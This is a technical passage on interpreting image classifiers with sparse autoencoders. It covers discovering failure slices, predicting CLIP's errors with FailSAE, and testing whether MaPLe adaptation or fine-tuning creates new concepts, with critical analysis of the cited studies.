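The engineer then tests "reeds" on the second half of the images. Suppose it is active on 120 of another 1,000 heron images. The classifier gets 41 of those 120 wrong (34%), and 158 of the other 880 (18%). The difference is smaller than before, which is common because a search for the largest differences tends to pick ones that chance has inflated. The engineer tested only one latent this time, and the remaining difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

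This search needs many errors per class. Searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes with PatchSAE's 49,152 latents would take about 49 million comparisons. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so a classifier with 80% accuracy makes about ten errors per class. With the same correction, a latent would pass only if it were active on all ten errors and none of the 40 correct predictions. It's more practical to search a few important classes and collect more images of them. The engineer can also leave out latents that are rarely active on the class, as long as this choice doesn't depend on which predictions were wrong.

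*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar comparison between any two sets of images. It compares the whole distribution of each latent's activations between the sets and ranks the latents by how much the distributions differ. In the paper's tests, both sets showed the same main object, such as a dog, but a small share of the images in each also contained a second object, such as a surfboard in one set and a motorcycle in the other. The descriptions from the latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the correct words, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method that captions images.

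An engineer could use errors as one set and correct predictions as the other. The ranking would have a top entry even if the sets differed only by chance, so the engineer would still need the correction and the second set of images.

A dictionary may also lack a latent for what the errors have in common. For such cases, Flora and colleagues train a small model to distinguish the two sets directly from the embeddings, then have a language model describe the few most distinctive images.

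### Errors with the same cause

The 50 errors with reeds may not all have the same cause. Reeds might hide the legs in some pictures and resemble a crane's habitat in others. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training images made them more or less likely.

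For a linear classifier, their method tends to group two images when this product is large:

[(y − q) · (y′ − q′)] × [x · x′]

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the two images, and q and q′ are the predicted class probabilities. The vectors y and y′ have a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Two images need similar embeddings and similar mistakes to be grouped together, so herons mistaken for cranes would tend to form a different group from herons mistaken for storks. The method also identifies the training images that contributed most to a group's errors, which can't be done with latents.

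### Predicting failures with FailSAE

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, use latents to predict whether CLIP's zero-shot answer is wrong. Their dictionary has 49,152 latents and decomposes the patch tokens and class token from CLIP's second-to-last layer. They average each latent's activation over the tokens, keep the 300 highest averages, and give them to a five-layer network that chooses among four outcomes:

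- The answer is correct.
- The answer is an error on an ordinary image.
- The answer is an error on an unfamiliar image, meaning one that the researchers altered with noise, blur, spatter or a change in colour saturation.
- The answer is an error on an adversarial image, which someone has altered to fool the classifier.

Training has three stages. First, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations in the usual way. The researchers then freeze it and train the five-layer network to predict the outcomes. Finally, they train both together, so the dictionary also changes to make failures easier to predict.

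The table shows how well several methods separate correct answers from errors, measured by ROC-AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. SuperMentor, the strongest of the other methods that Ma and colleagues tested, learns to predict failures directly from the images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations, no dictionary | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| FailSAE without the third stage | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
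| FailSAE without the second stage | 0.908 | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| SuperMentor | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| Complete FailSAE | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

FailSAE is the best method here, but an ordinary dictionary is not enough, since FailSAE without its third stage does clearly worse than SuperMentor. Some of that stage's benefit may come from extra data, because it uses a second sample of labelled failures.

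FailSAE's advantage is also smaller when it has to choose among all four outcomes. On ImageNet it was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for SuperMentor. The comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, CLIP's own confidence in its answer. The test images also had the same kinds of alteration as the training images, so the results don't show whether FailSAE would recognise failures on other unfamiliar images.

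Ma and colleagues also looked at which concepts accompany failures. They listed the 1,000 latents most often active when CLIP answered correctly, and made a similar list for each kind of error. Of the latents for correct answers, 703 were specific to particular classes, compared with 586 for errors on ordinary images, 616 for errors on altered images and 627 for errors on adversarial ones. The rest respond to many classes, and include some for visual styles. In the case of sports cars, for example, a latent that responds to open convertibles dropped off the list when the images were noisy or blurred.

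This plausibly describes the failures but only partly explains them. An image that shows little of its object activates fewer class-specific latents and is also harder to classify, so the pattern would appear even if those latents had no effect on CLIP's answer. Comparing each altered image with its original would at least keep the object the same. The figures also don't show which concept caused a particular error, and the five-layer network has no simple weights that would explain why it predicted a failure.

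The direct evidence that latents cause errors comes from one picture of a truck that CLIP had classified as an automobile. Ma and colleagues switched off latents associated with automobiles until their failure predictor accepted the new answer, "truck". A useful test would measure how many errors this corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong.

They had more success with patch attacks, in which someone adds a small misleading patch to an image. They covered one region at a time, looking for one that, when covered, led FailSAE to predict with high confidence that CLIP was right. This corrected 81.2% of the failures caused by patch attacks on ImageNet. The method uses only FailSAE's prediction, so another accurate failure predictor might do just as well without any concepts.

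### Finding slices through a concept bottleneck

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, look for failure slices in bottlenecks with labelled concepts. Their method first selects the concepts that most affect the classifier's wrong answers. Let ĉᵢ be the predicted probability that concept i is present, and ŷ the predicted class probabilities. The score for concept i is

(1 − ĉᵢ) D(ŷ with ĉᵢ set to 0, ŷ) + ĉᵢ D(ŷ with ĉᵢ set to 1, ŷ)

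where D measures how much the class probabilities change. The method averages this score over the errors of each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. The score can overlook confident mistakes. If the bottleneck wrongly gives "medium size" a probability of 0.99, the effect of correcting it to 0 counts for only 1% in the score.

The second step groups the misclassified images by their predictions for the selected concepts, favouring groups whose members share both the true and the predicted values. The third step describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

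Comparing true and predicted values separates two kinds of failure. In one slice from Waterbirds, the bottleneck classified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labeled medium-sized are waterbirds. The classifier got about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the background alone doesn't explain these errors.

In other slices, the bottleneck predicted the main concepts correctly but still chose the wrong class, typically because that combination of concepts was rare in training. One CelebA slice contained blonde men without big noses. Only about 1.5% of the men fit that description, compared with about 22% of the women. In these cases, the weighting of the concepts needs to change, and more training images with the rare combination would probably help.

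To test CB-SLICE, Konforti and colleagues matched each known failing group with the most similar slice and checked the slice's ten most typical images. On Waterbirds, an average of 83% of those images belonged to the known group, compared with 62% for Domino, an earlier slice-discovery method, on the same bottleneck. CB-SLICE did as well as or better than the other methods on all four datasets.

The test favours CB-SLICE in two ways. CB-SLICE groups only misclassified images, which on these datasets are likely to come from the known failing groups, while methods such as Domino also include correct predictions. The concept sets also contain the cues that define those groups, such as the background in Waterbirds and blonde hair in CelebA. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels. Automatic labelling supplied some of the labels for a dataset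 of cats and dogs, but the researchers still added the indoor and outdoor attributes that define its failing groups.

Replacing the labelled concepts with latents would remove the need for a list of concepts and could reveal a failure that depends on a cue nobody thought to label. Most of the method would still work, since the engineer could switch latents off or raise them to their usual values. But a latent's activation has no correct value to check it against, so the method could no longer distinguish mispredicted concepts from rare combinations. An engineer could use latents to find the slice, then have people label a few dozen of its images for the concepts that seem to define it.

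### When a convincing label is wrong

A slice can have a description that fits all its images even if the classifier doesn't generally fail on images with that description. Suppose a classifier mislabels 15% of all heron images and 45 of the 300 that show snow, which is also 15%. A search for groups with many errors could return 20 of the snowy images, 18 of them misclassified. "Herons in snow" would describe all 20, but the classifier is no more likely to fail on herons in snow than on other herons.

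*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such descriptions mislead people. The researchers gave 15 computer science students groups of images in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. The groups came from Domino, a similar method called PlaneSpot, or random samples of the model's errors. The students described where they thought the model failed, and the researchers collected up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the object overall.

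Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors, so slice discovery can help. But descriptions that fitted most of the images shown were no more likely to be correct. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two methods. Students also interpreted the same images differently, and all three who saw a slice gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

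Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend testing each description on more images, including some that might contradict it. Labelling those images by hand takes time. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find all the examples that match a description. Its examples are text, but a multimodal model could do the same for images.

The earlier test of the "reeds" latent doesn't replace this one, because it selected images by the latent's activation rather than by whether they showed reeds. Suppose people now label which images in the second set of herons show reeds, and the classifier gets 18% of those wrong, about the same as for herons in general. The latent still predicts errors, since the classifier misclassified 34% of the images selected by its activation, but reeds don't explain them. Before collecting more pictures of herons in reeds,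 the engineer should look at the misclassified images that activate the latent but show no reeds. If most of them show birds behind branches or wire fences, the classifier may be failing on partly hidden birds, and the next test should use pictures of those.

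## Comparing concepts before and after prompt-based adaptation

Further training often corrects a classifier's errors, but higher accuracy doesn't show what has changed inside the model. A model that gets better at recognising herons may now detect curved necks it used to miss, or it may detect the same features as before and connect them to the right class. An engineer with a named dictionary needs to know which happened, because the old latents and their names stay useful only if the adapted model still uses the same concepts.

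Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE, their dictionary for the patch tokens in CLIP's second-to-last layer, to compare the original CLIP with versions that a method called MaPLe had adapted to 11 datasets. They concluded that most of the improvement came from remapping, in which existing concepts gain new connections to classes.

### How MaPLe adapts CLIP

In *MaPLe*, Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) adapt CLIP by inserting a few learned vectors, called prompt tokens, among the tokens that each encoder processes. CLIP's own weights don't change. Two prompt tokens join the words of the class name in the text encoder, and two join the patch tokens and the class token in the image encoder. Each of the first nine layers gets its own pair, and the remaining layers keep processing the last pair.

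Linear layers compute the image encoder's learned tokens from the text encoder's, so training adjusts both encoders together. The tokens and linear layers add 3.55 million parameters, or 2.85% of CLIP's own parameter count.

Training uses 16 labelled images per class. The adapted model then classifies images the same way as zero-shot CLIP. It needs only a name for each class, so it can also handle classes it was not trained on.

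To test this, researchers split the classes of each dataset in half. They train the tokens on one half, the base classes, and leave out the other, the novel classes. They test each half separately, so the model never has to choose between a base class and a novel one.

### Following the same latents through both models

Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on the original CLIP and used the same dictionary for the adapted models. For each class and latent, they counted the active patches (those above PatchSAE's threshold of 0.2) across the training images of that class, once with CLIP's image encoder and once with MaPLe's.

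They then set an upper bound based on the 50 most active latents and a lower bound based on the top 100, and sorted the latents into groups. In this invented example for one class of satellite images, the upper bound is 5,000 patches and the lower bound is 2,000:

| Latent | Patches before | Patches after | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| aerial view | 9,000 | 8,500 | High in both |
| farmland | 1,000 | 6,000 | Low to high |
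| fabric | 7,000 | 1,500 | High to low |
| lawn | 3,000 | 8,000 | None |

The "lawn" latent became much more common, but it started between the two bounds, so it doesn't count as a change. The method also doesn't measure how strongly a latent is active once it passes 0.2. If an activation rises from 0.3 to 3.0 in the same patches, the count stays the same. Activations can therefore differ even when few latents fall into the two changed groups.

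### Results on 11 datasets

For the base classes, the table gives the accuracy and the average number of latents per class in each group. Lim and colleagues describe the latent counts as normalised, so the proportions are more informative than the absolute values.

| Dataset | High in both | Low to high | High to low | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32% | 88.07% |
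| Caltech101 (objects) | 11.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 92.57% | 97.49% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 | 42.61% | 73.07% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 53.12% | 75.17% |
| OxfordPets | 11.11 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 85.41% | 92.04% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 10.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 66.56% | 81.13% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 11.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 68.74% | 77.89% |
| Food101 | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.85% | 87.26% |
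| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 69.88% | 73.80% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 10.10 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 21.72% | 31.19% |
| Stanford Cars | 11.18 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 53.45% | 56.16% |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by almost 32 points, with about one newly high latent per hundred classes. On EuroSAT, accuracy rose by 30 points, and 37% of the latents in the "high in both" and "low to high" groups were newly high (4.1 of 11.0). That share was 16% on DTD and at most about 2% on the other datasets.

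If newly active concepts were the main source of improvement, the datasets that improved most should have the most newly high latents. Lim and colleagues measure improvement as the share of CLIP's errors that adaptation removes:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100 − accuracy before)

Flowers102 ranks highest on this measure, at 73%, followed by Caltech101 at 66%, EuroSAT at 53% and DTD at 47%. Flowers102 and Caltech101 have almost no newly high latents, so large improvements can occur while the list of strongly active latents stays almost the same.

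### Classifying with only a few latents

Both models activate similar latents, but this overlap doesn't show that the latents matter for classification. Lim and colleagues tested this by replacing the layer-11 activations with PatchSAE's reconstruction and masking some of the latents. They either kept only the top k latents of each class and set the rest to zero, or removed the top k and kept the rest. They tried values of k from 1 to 1,000.

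Keeping more of each class's top latents steadily raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, and removing more of them steadily lowered it. Masking the same number of random latents had little effect until the number became large, as did masking latents common across the whole dataset. The top latents of a class therefore carry much of the information that distinguishes it from other classes.

The mask seems to depend on each image's correct class. If so, it reveals part of the answer, because a picture of a lily keeps only the latents typical of lilies. This could inflate accuracy when few latents are kept, though it helps both models and so matters less when comparing them.

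(A footnote in the paper states that the researchers add the reconstruction error back to the activations. With every latent kept, this would have prevented the 3.4-point loss of ImageNet accuracy mentioned earlier, so they seem to have left the error out of these tests.)

MaPLe classified better than CLIP with the same number of latents, whichever model the researchers used to choose them. For artichokes and sword lilies, the correlations between patch counts before and after adaptation were 0.98 and 0.99. Yet when the researchers kept only the top two latents, MaPLe recognised the flowers and CLIP didn't. The result was similar for king proteas, which had a correlation of 0.99.

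This is the most direct evidence for new connections, but different activation values could also explain the result. Both models use the same list of latents, but each apparently supplies its own activation values. If MaPLe activates a petal latent more strongly than CLIP does, it could classify better without any new connection. Giving both models the same activation values would rule this out.

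### Where the new connections could be

PatchSAE decomposes the activations that enter the image encoder's last layer, which is followed only by a projection. MaPLe leaves the weights of both the layer and the projection unchanged. Its learned tokens can still influence the last layer, but MaPLe directly changes the text embeddings that represent the classes.

A simplified example shows how this can alter a prediction. Suppose an image of a king protea has activations of 2.0 for "spiky petals" and 1.0 for "pink", both before and after adaptation. The connection between a latent and a class is the dot product of the latent's dictionary vector and the class's text embedding, ignoring the last layer. With these invented connections, the image's scores are:

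| Class | Connection to "spiky petals" | Connection to "pink" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| King protea, before | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Artichoke, before | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| King protea, after | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Artichoke, after | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The prediction changes from artichoke to king protea although the image encoder does exactly what it did before.

A method called CoOp shows that such changes can produce very large gains. CoOp learns tokens only for the text encoder, so every image embedding, and every latent activation in the image encoder, stays the same as in CLIP. Khattak and colleagues report these accuracies on base classes:

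| Dataset | CLIP | CoOp (text encoder only) | MaPLe (both encoders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 72.08% | 97.60% | 95.92% |
| DTD | 53.24% | 79.44% | 80.36% |
| EuroSAT | 56.48% | 92.19% | 94.07% |

(These figures are higher than those Lim and colleagues measured on the same datasets, for CLIP as well as MaPLe, so only comparisons within one paper are meaningful.)

The overlap of latents suggests that existing visual concepts are enough for adaptation, and the CoOp results are stronger evidence for this. Even on EuroSAT, where MaPLe activated many additional latents, CoOp was almost as accurate without changing any latents.

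They also make the overlap less surprising. Since MaPLe can improve by moving the text embeddings, it has less need to change the image encoder. This doesn't mean that the image encoder contributes nothing, because adapting it alone also works well. Khattak and colleagues tested each option with learned tokens in several layers and averaged the results over the same 11 datasets:

| Encoder with learned tokens | Base classes | Novel classes |
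|---|---|---|
| Neither (CLIP) | 69.34% | 74.22% |
| Image encoder only | 80.24% | 73.43% |
| Text encoder only | 81.72% | 73.81% |
| Both (MaPLe) | 82.28% | 75.14% |

Repeating the PatchSAE analysis on the model with learned tokens only in the image encoder would test remapping more strictly. That model's text embeddings don't change, so the whole improvement of about 11 points on base classes has to come through the image encoder. If the top latents still overlapped almost completely, the improvement would have to come from changes that the counts don't record, such as how strongly each latent is active.

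### What happened to the untrained classes

In Lim and colleagues' tests, accuracy on novel classes rose on seven datasets and fell on four. It fell from 62.42% to 55.77% on EuroSAT and from 66.46% to 60.63% on Stanford Cars, and by less than one percentage point on Flowers102 and OxfordPets.

Remapping could cause such losses. MaPLe combines every class name with the same learned text tokens, which are trained to separate the base classes. These tokens may move the embeddings of novel classes to worse positions, so that concepts the image encoder still detects count towards the wrong class. CoOp's average accuracy on novel classes was 63.22%, 11 points below CLIP's, even though CoOp leaves the image encoder unchanged.

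The Stanford Cars result fits this explanation. Among its novel classes, only 0.16 latents per class became high and 0.12 stopped being high, so the loss of almost 6 points probably has more to do with the connections than with the concepts.

The results for EuroSAT are less clear. Its novel classes had 2.3 newly high latents and 1.0 that were no longer high, the most of any dataset in both groups. The fall in accuracy could come from the text embeddings, latents that help identify the base classes but cause errors on the novel ones, or both. The fall may also not be reliable, since Khattak and colleagues found that MaPLe raised accuracy on EuroSAT's novel classes from 64.05% to 73.23%, averaged over three training runs.

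Lower accuracy on novel classes is therefore compatible with remapping but isn't evidence for it. It also doesn't mean that the model has permanently lost any concepts, because the original weights are unchanged. An engineer who wants to classify the novel classes can leave out the learned tokens and use the original CLIP model.

### Newly active concepts in satellite images

Lim and colleagues looked more closely at EuroSAT's class for herbaceous vegetation. Latents for satellite or aeroplane pictures in general were highly active in both models. Latents specific to the class became highly active only after adaptation, while some irrelevant ones became less active. In their appendix, they describe this as initial evidence that adaptation can activate additional class-related latents. They leave the possibility that adaptation improves the model's perception to future work.

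Lim and colleagues interpret this class in two ways. In the main text, they use it as a second example of remapping, alongside the king protea, because MaPLe classified the images correctly from latents that both models activate. But the correlation between the patch counts was only 0.82, and in their ICLR conference slides they use the same class to illustrate the introduction of new concepts.

Both processes could be at work, but "new concepts" is misleading because PatchSAE's latents were learned from the original CLIP's activations on ImageNet and fixed before the comparison. A latent that becomes more active on satellite images after MaPLe adaptation corresponds to a direction CLIP already used on other images. MaPLe therefore changes more than the connections between concepts and classes, but it doesn't add a concept to the dictionary.

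### What a shared dictionary can hide

The study could not have found a new latent even if adaptation had created a new concept, because it used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original CLIP for both models. Nothing in that training would lead the autoencoder to learn a direction that only the adapted model uses, so it describes the adapted model entirely in terms of the original's concepts.

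The old dictionary may reconstruct a new concept's direction without any error. Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, and the dictionary has the vectors (1, 0) for "green" and (0, 1) for "stripes". Adaptation then creates one new concept, such as a type of crop, with the direction (0.6, 0.8). The old dictionary reconstructs it perfectly as 0.6 "green" plus 0.8 "stripes". Someone comparing the two models would see two familiar latents become more active and might wrongly conclude that adaptation had reused them.

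PatchSAE's dictionary has far more vectors than the activations have dimensions, so it can probably express at least part of almost any new direction. Some of EuroSAT's newly high latents could be fragments of a new concept, although their reference images looked relevant to the class. Whatever the dictionary can't express ends up in the reconstruction error, which the counts don't include.

Lim and colleagues ran two tests to justify using PatchSAE on the adapted models. In the first, on all 11 datasets, they used either CLIP's or MaPLe's image encoder to choose each class's top latents, then classified the images with either model. Accuracy depended on which model classified the images but hardly on which one chose the latents. This is good evidence that largely the same PatchSAE latents characterise a class in both models. But it doesn't refute the objection, because both sets of latents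 come from the original dictionary.

In the second, more relevant test, the researchers trained another dictionary on the activations of MaPLe after adapting it to ImageNet, and repeated the masking experiment with every combination of dictionary and classifier. The results were consistent with the earlier ones. If the adapted model depended heavily on directions missing from the original dictionary, its own dictionary would probably preserve its accuracy noticeably better.

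However, they trained this second dictionary only for ImageNet, where a new direction was unlikely to matter much. Adaptation raised accuracy on ImageNet's base classes by only 3.9 points and produced 0.12 newly high latents per class, and the original dictionary had also been trained on ImageNet pictures. A dictionary for the model adapted to EuroSAT or DTD would have tested the objection where it is most plausible. The experiment also compared accuracies rather than dictionary vectors, and two dictionaries with different directions can give similar accuracy.

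The masking experiments give a partial answer. If the researchers did leave out the reconstruction error, the classifier received only what PatchSAE could express, and MaPLe still did better than CLIP, so at least some of its advantage remains without the information in that error. Keeping all of PatchSAE's latents and measuring what share of the EuroSAT improvement remains would show how much. However, this test would mistake a new concept for existing ones if PatchSAE could rebuild it from old latents. Detecting such a concept would require comparing dictionaries trained separately on the two models.

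The adaptation method, MaPLe, also favours reusing existing concepts. Its learned tokens affect the patch tokens only through frozen layers, whose weights CLIP's original training fitted to its original concepts. The learned tokens can therefore probably strengthen or weaken existing patterns more easily than they can create unfamiliar ones. Training that updates the weights is less constrained and can have much larger effects. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning "completely changes the representations" in CLIP's image encoder.

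## Testing whether fine-tuning the weights creates new concepts

Fine-tuning usually means updating the encoder's own weights. Several experimental designs could in principle detect new concepts that PatchSAE's fixed dictionary would miss, but each could also make an old concept look new.

### What counts as new

A latent can be new in three ways. Its dictionary vector can point in a new direction, it can be active on a different set of images from any earlier latent, or it can get a name that no earlier latent had. In this invented example, the original encoder has a "stripes" latent with the vector (1, 0). It is active on images of zebras, tabby cats and barcodes, most strongly on zebras.

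| Effect of fine-tuning | Vector | Images that activate the latent | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes move to another direction | (0, 1), new | Same | stripes |
| The latent stops responding to cats and barcodes | (1, 0) | Zebras only, new | zebra, new |
| Barcodes now activate it slightly more than zebras do | (1, 0) | Same | barcode, new |

A new name is the weakest evidence that fine-tuning has created a new concept, because the name depends on the vocabulary and on the few images that activate the concept most strongly. A new direction makes the old dictionary unusable for that concept, but the encoder may still detect exactly what it did before. A new pattern of activation is closest to what people usually mean by a new concept.

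A new pattern may still combine things the original encoder already detected, such as stripes and the shape of a horse. An engineer can check this by training a linear probe to predict the new latent's activations from the original encoder's activations. If the probe predicts them well on images it wasn't trained on, the original encoder already had the information in a usable form, and fine-tuning only gave that information a separate latent.

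### Applying the old dictionary to the new encoder

The cheapest design runs the fine-tuned encoder's activations through the old dictionary and measures what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x and x̄ is the average activation. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a method that ignores the image and always returns the average.

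*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* trains a dictionary of 2,048 latents, with 16 active per image, on CLIP's final image embeddings of ImageNet. The paper then fine-tunes the image encoder's weights together with a linear classifier for ten passes over ImageNet, and applies the original dictionary to the updated encoder's embeddings.

They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three versions that limit how far the model moves from the original CLIP. WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. An L2 penalty keeps each image's embedding close to its original value. SAE-FT, their own method, penalises changes to an image's embedding that the dictionary can't express. It also penalises activating latents that were inactive for that image in the original CLIP.

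| Encoder | FVU | Overlap of active latents | CKA with the original | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 81.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 81.7% |
| L2 penalty | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 82.8% |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 82.9% |

(The accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning and WiSE-FT come from earlier papers.)

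The overlap is the number of latents active for an image in both encoders, divided by the number active in either. The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of semantic concepts. But if each encoder activates 16 latents, an overlap of 0.19 means about 5 of the 16 stay the same. A latent that stops being active on one image may also remain active on others.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two encoders arrange the same images relative to one another. Rotating the whole space doesn't change CKA, so rotation alone can't explain the fall to 0.40. However, CKA does change when some concepts become stronger. If an encoder represents 100 unrelated concepts equally strongly and fine-tuning makes ten of them six times stronger, CKA falls to 0.39, even though no concept has appeared or disappeared.

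Rotation of the existing concepts would explain an FVU of 1.28, because the old dictionary's vectors would then point in the wrong directions. Stronger concepts alone wouldn't explain it, since the old dictionary could still express them. Rotation combined with a change in strengths could therefore produce both figures without any new concepts.

Adding the same vector to every embedding can also raise FVU, because this autoencoder has no learned offset. If fine-tuning adds a vector that the dictionary can't express, and its squared length equals the variance, FVU rises from 0.22 to about 1.22 even though the differences between images are unchanged.

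The gentler versions are more informative. With the L2 penalty, accuracy rose by 14.5 points while the old dictionary explained almost as much of the embeddings as before. Because the penalty didn't use the dictionary, this result is good evidence that large improvements don't require new directions in the final embedding. SAE-FT gave a similar result, but its training used the dictionary, so a low FVU was part of the objective.

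Fine-tuning can instead change the relative strength of concepts the model already has. In one SAE-FT example, the original CLIP classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. Latents for both kinds of ship were active, but "schooner" was stronger. After fine-tuning, "pirate ship" was stronger and the model classified the picture correctly.

ImageNet is an easy case, though, because CLIP already recognises most of its classes. The original model's F1 score, averaged over the classes, was only 8.7 out of 100 on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife-camera pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 47.2, the L2 penalty to 48.1 and SAE-FT to 49.6. Staying close to the original embeddings evidently didn't lower the score there, but the researchers measured FVU only on ImageNet. FVU can also miss rare concepts, because a concept that appears in one in a thousand images barely affects it.

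### Applying a new dictionary to the old encoder

A dictionary trained on the fine-tuned encoder can contain latents for concepts that the original encoder lacked. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) used this design for Mammo-CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on mammograms and radiology reports. Nakka compared the original image encoder with versions whose weights had all been fine-tuned to detect either suspicious calcifications or masses. He trained one dictionary of 16,384 latents on the calcification version and applied it to all the image encoders he compared.

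Fine-tuning raised ROC-AUC from 0.933 to 0.979 for calcifications and from 0.763 to 0.855 for masses, measured with the dictionary's reconstructions in place of the original activations. The original encoder therefore already had most of the information needed to detect calcifications. Because its score for masses was lower, there is more room for fine-tuning to have created a new concept for them.

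After fine-tuning, latent 13867 became the dominant signal for calcifications, and in the examples shown it was active in the region radiologists had marked. Nakka interprets this as the model amplifying a clinically meaningful feature. Latent 15699, which responds to background, was active both before and after fine-tuning, whether or not the image showed a calcification.

Nakka also tested whether the ten most active latents for each finding were active in the right place. He drew boxes around the strongest activations and compared them with the radiologists' boxes, using a precision score with a maximum of 1. For calcifications, the average over the ten latents rose from 0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.11 after. For masses, it rose from 0.03 to 0.17, although three of the ten latents scored zero.

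These figures could mean that fine-tuning created a new concept, strengthened an existing one, or changed the direction that represents it. If the original encoder represented calcifications along a different direction, latent 13867 would respond weakly to them even though the concept was present. The comparison also favors the fine-tuned encoder, because the dictionary was fitted to it. Training a second dictionary on the original encoder would help distinguish these explanations.

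### Training separate dictionaries and matching their latents

An engineer can train a separate dictionary for each encoder, so that neither encoder's activations have to be expressed in concepts learned from the other, and then look for latents in the new dictionary that have no match in the old one. If fine-tuning has rotated the activation space, the dictionary vectors won't match even for unchanged concepts, so it is better to compare the latents' activations on the same images.

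Dictionaries trained with different seeds also differ, even when they decompose the same encoder. Suppose 60% of the latents in the fine-tuned encoder's dictionary have a match in the original encoder's dictionary, so 40% seem new. If two dictionaries for the original encoder match on only 65% of their latents, fine-tuning accounts for only about 5 of those 40 percentage points. The engineer should measure the same baseline for the fine-tuned encoder, because its dictionaries may vary more from seed to seed.

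Latents can also split. If the old dictionary has a "dog" latent and the new one has "terrier" and "hound" latents, neither new latent will match "dog" well, even though the original encoder may already have distinguished terriers from hounds.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) matched dictionaries in this way across training. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet from random weights for 300 epochs (passes over the data). They trained a separate dictionary of 960 latents on the class tokens from each of the 12 layers at each saved checkpoint.

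They compared latents using Spearman correlation, which measures whether two latents rank the images in the same order. For each latent, they computed two scores:

- The correlation between its original activations and those it has when its dictionary runs on another checkpoint or layer. This score can be low if the concept has merely changed direction.
- Its highest correlation with any latent in the other checkpoint's own dictionary. This score can be low if that dictionary failed to learn the concept.

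They kept the higher of the two. This protects against both errors but makes latents look more continuous than they are, because the highest of several hundred correlations is usually above zero by chance.

The number of latents that respond mainly to one class rose during training, from 70 of 825 (8%) at epoch 1 to 461 of 1,406 (33%) at epoch 300. (These totals must pool several layers, since each dictionary has only 960 latents.) Activation patterns clearly changed, as one would expect when a network learns from scratch.

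The study is less useful for deciding when a particular concept first appeared. Järve and colleagues count a latent as present wherever its similarity score exceeds half of its best score at any other checkpoint or layer. If a latent's best correlation is only 0.2, it counts as present wherever the correlation exceeds 0.1, even if it has no real counterpart anywhere. They also trained only one dictionary per checkpoint and layer, and acknowledge that stronger claims would need several seeds.

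Their main finding is that the layer where a concept is easiest to detect often changes, especially early in training, and mostly towards earlier layers. The largest average shift was about 2.5 layers, while at most 4% of the latents from any checkpoint and layer moved deeper. If fine-tuning makes "fence" detectable at layer 9 instead of layer 11, someone who compares the encoders only at layer 9 will wrongly conclude that the concept is new. A comparison of encoders should therefore cover several layers.

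### Continuing to train the old dictionary

Another way to keep track of latents is to continue training the old dictionary on the fine-tuned model's activations. Each latent then usually still corresponds to the old latent with the same index, and the cosine similarity between their vectors shows how much the direction has changed.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models before and after training to accept images. A latent counted as adapted if it responded to visual input and its cosine similarity was among the lowest 25%. About 5%, 20% and 13% of latents in the three models met both criteria.

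These shares don't measure how much the models changed, because a quarter of the latents will always be in the lowest 25%, even if none has turned much. The vectors could also turn because training continued, or because the new training data came from image questions. A better baseline would be to continue training the dictionary for just as long on the original model's activations, using the same text.

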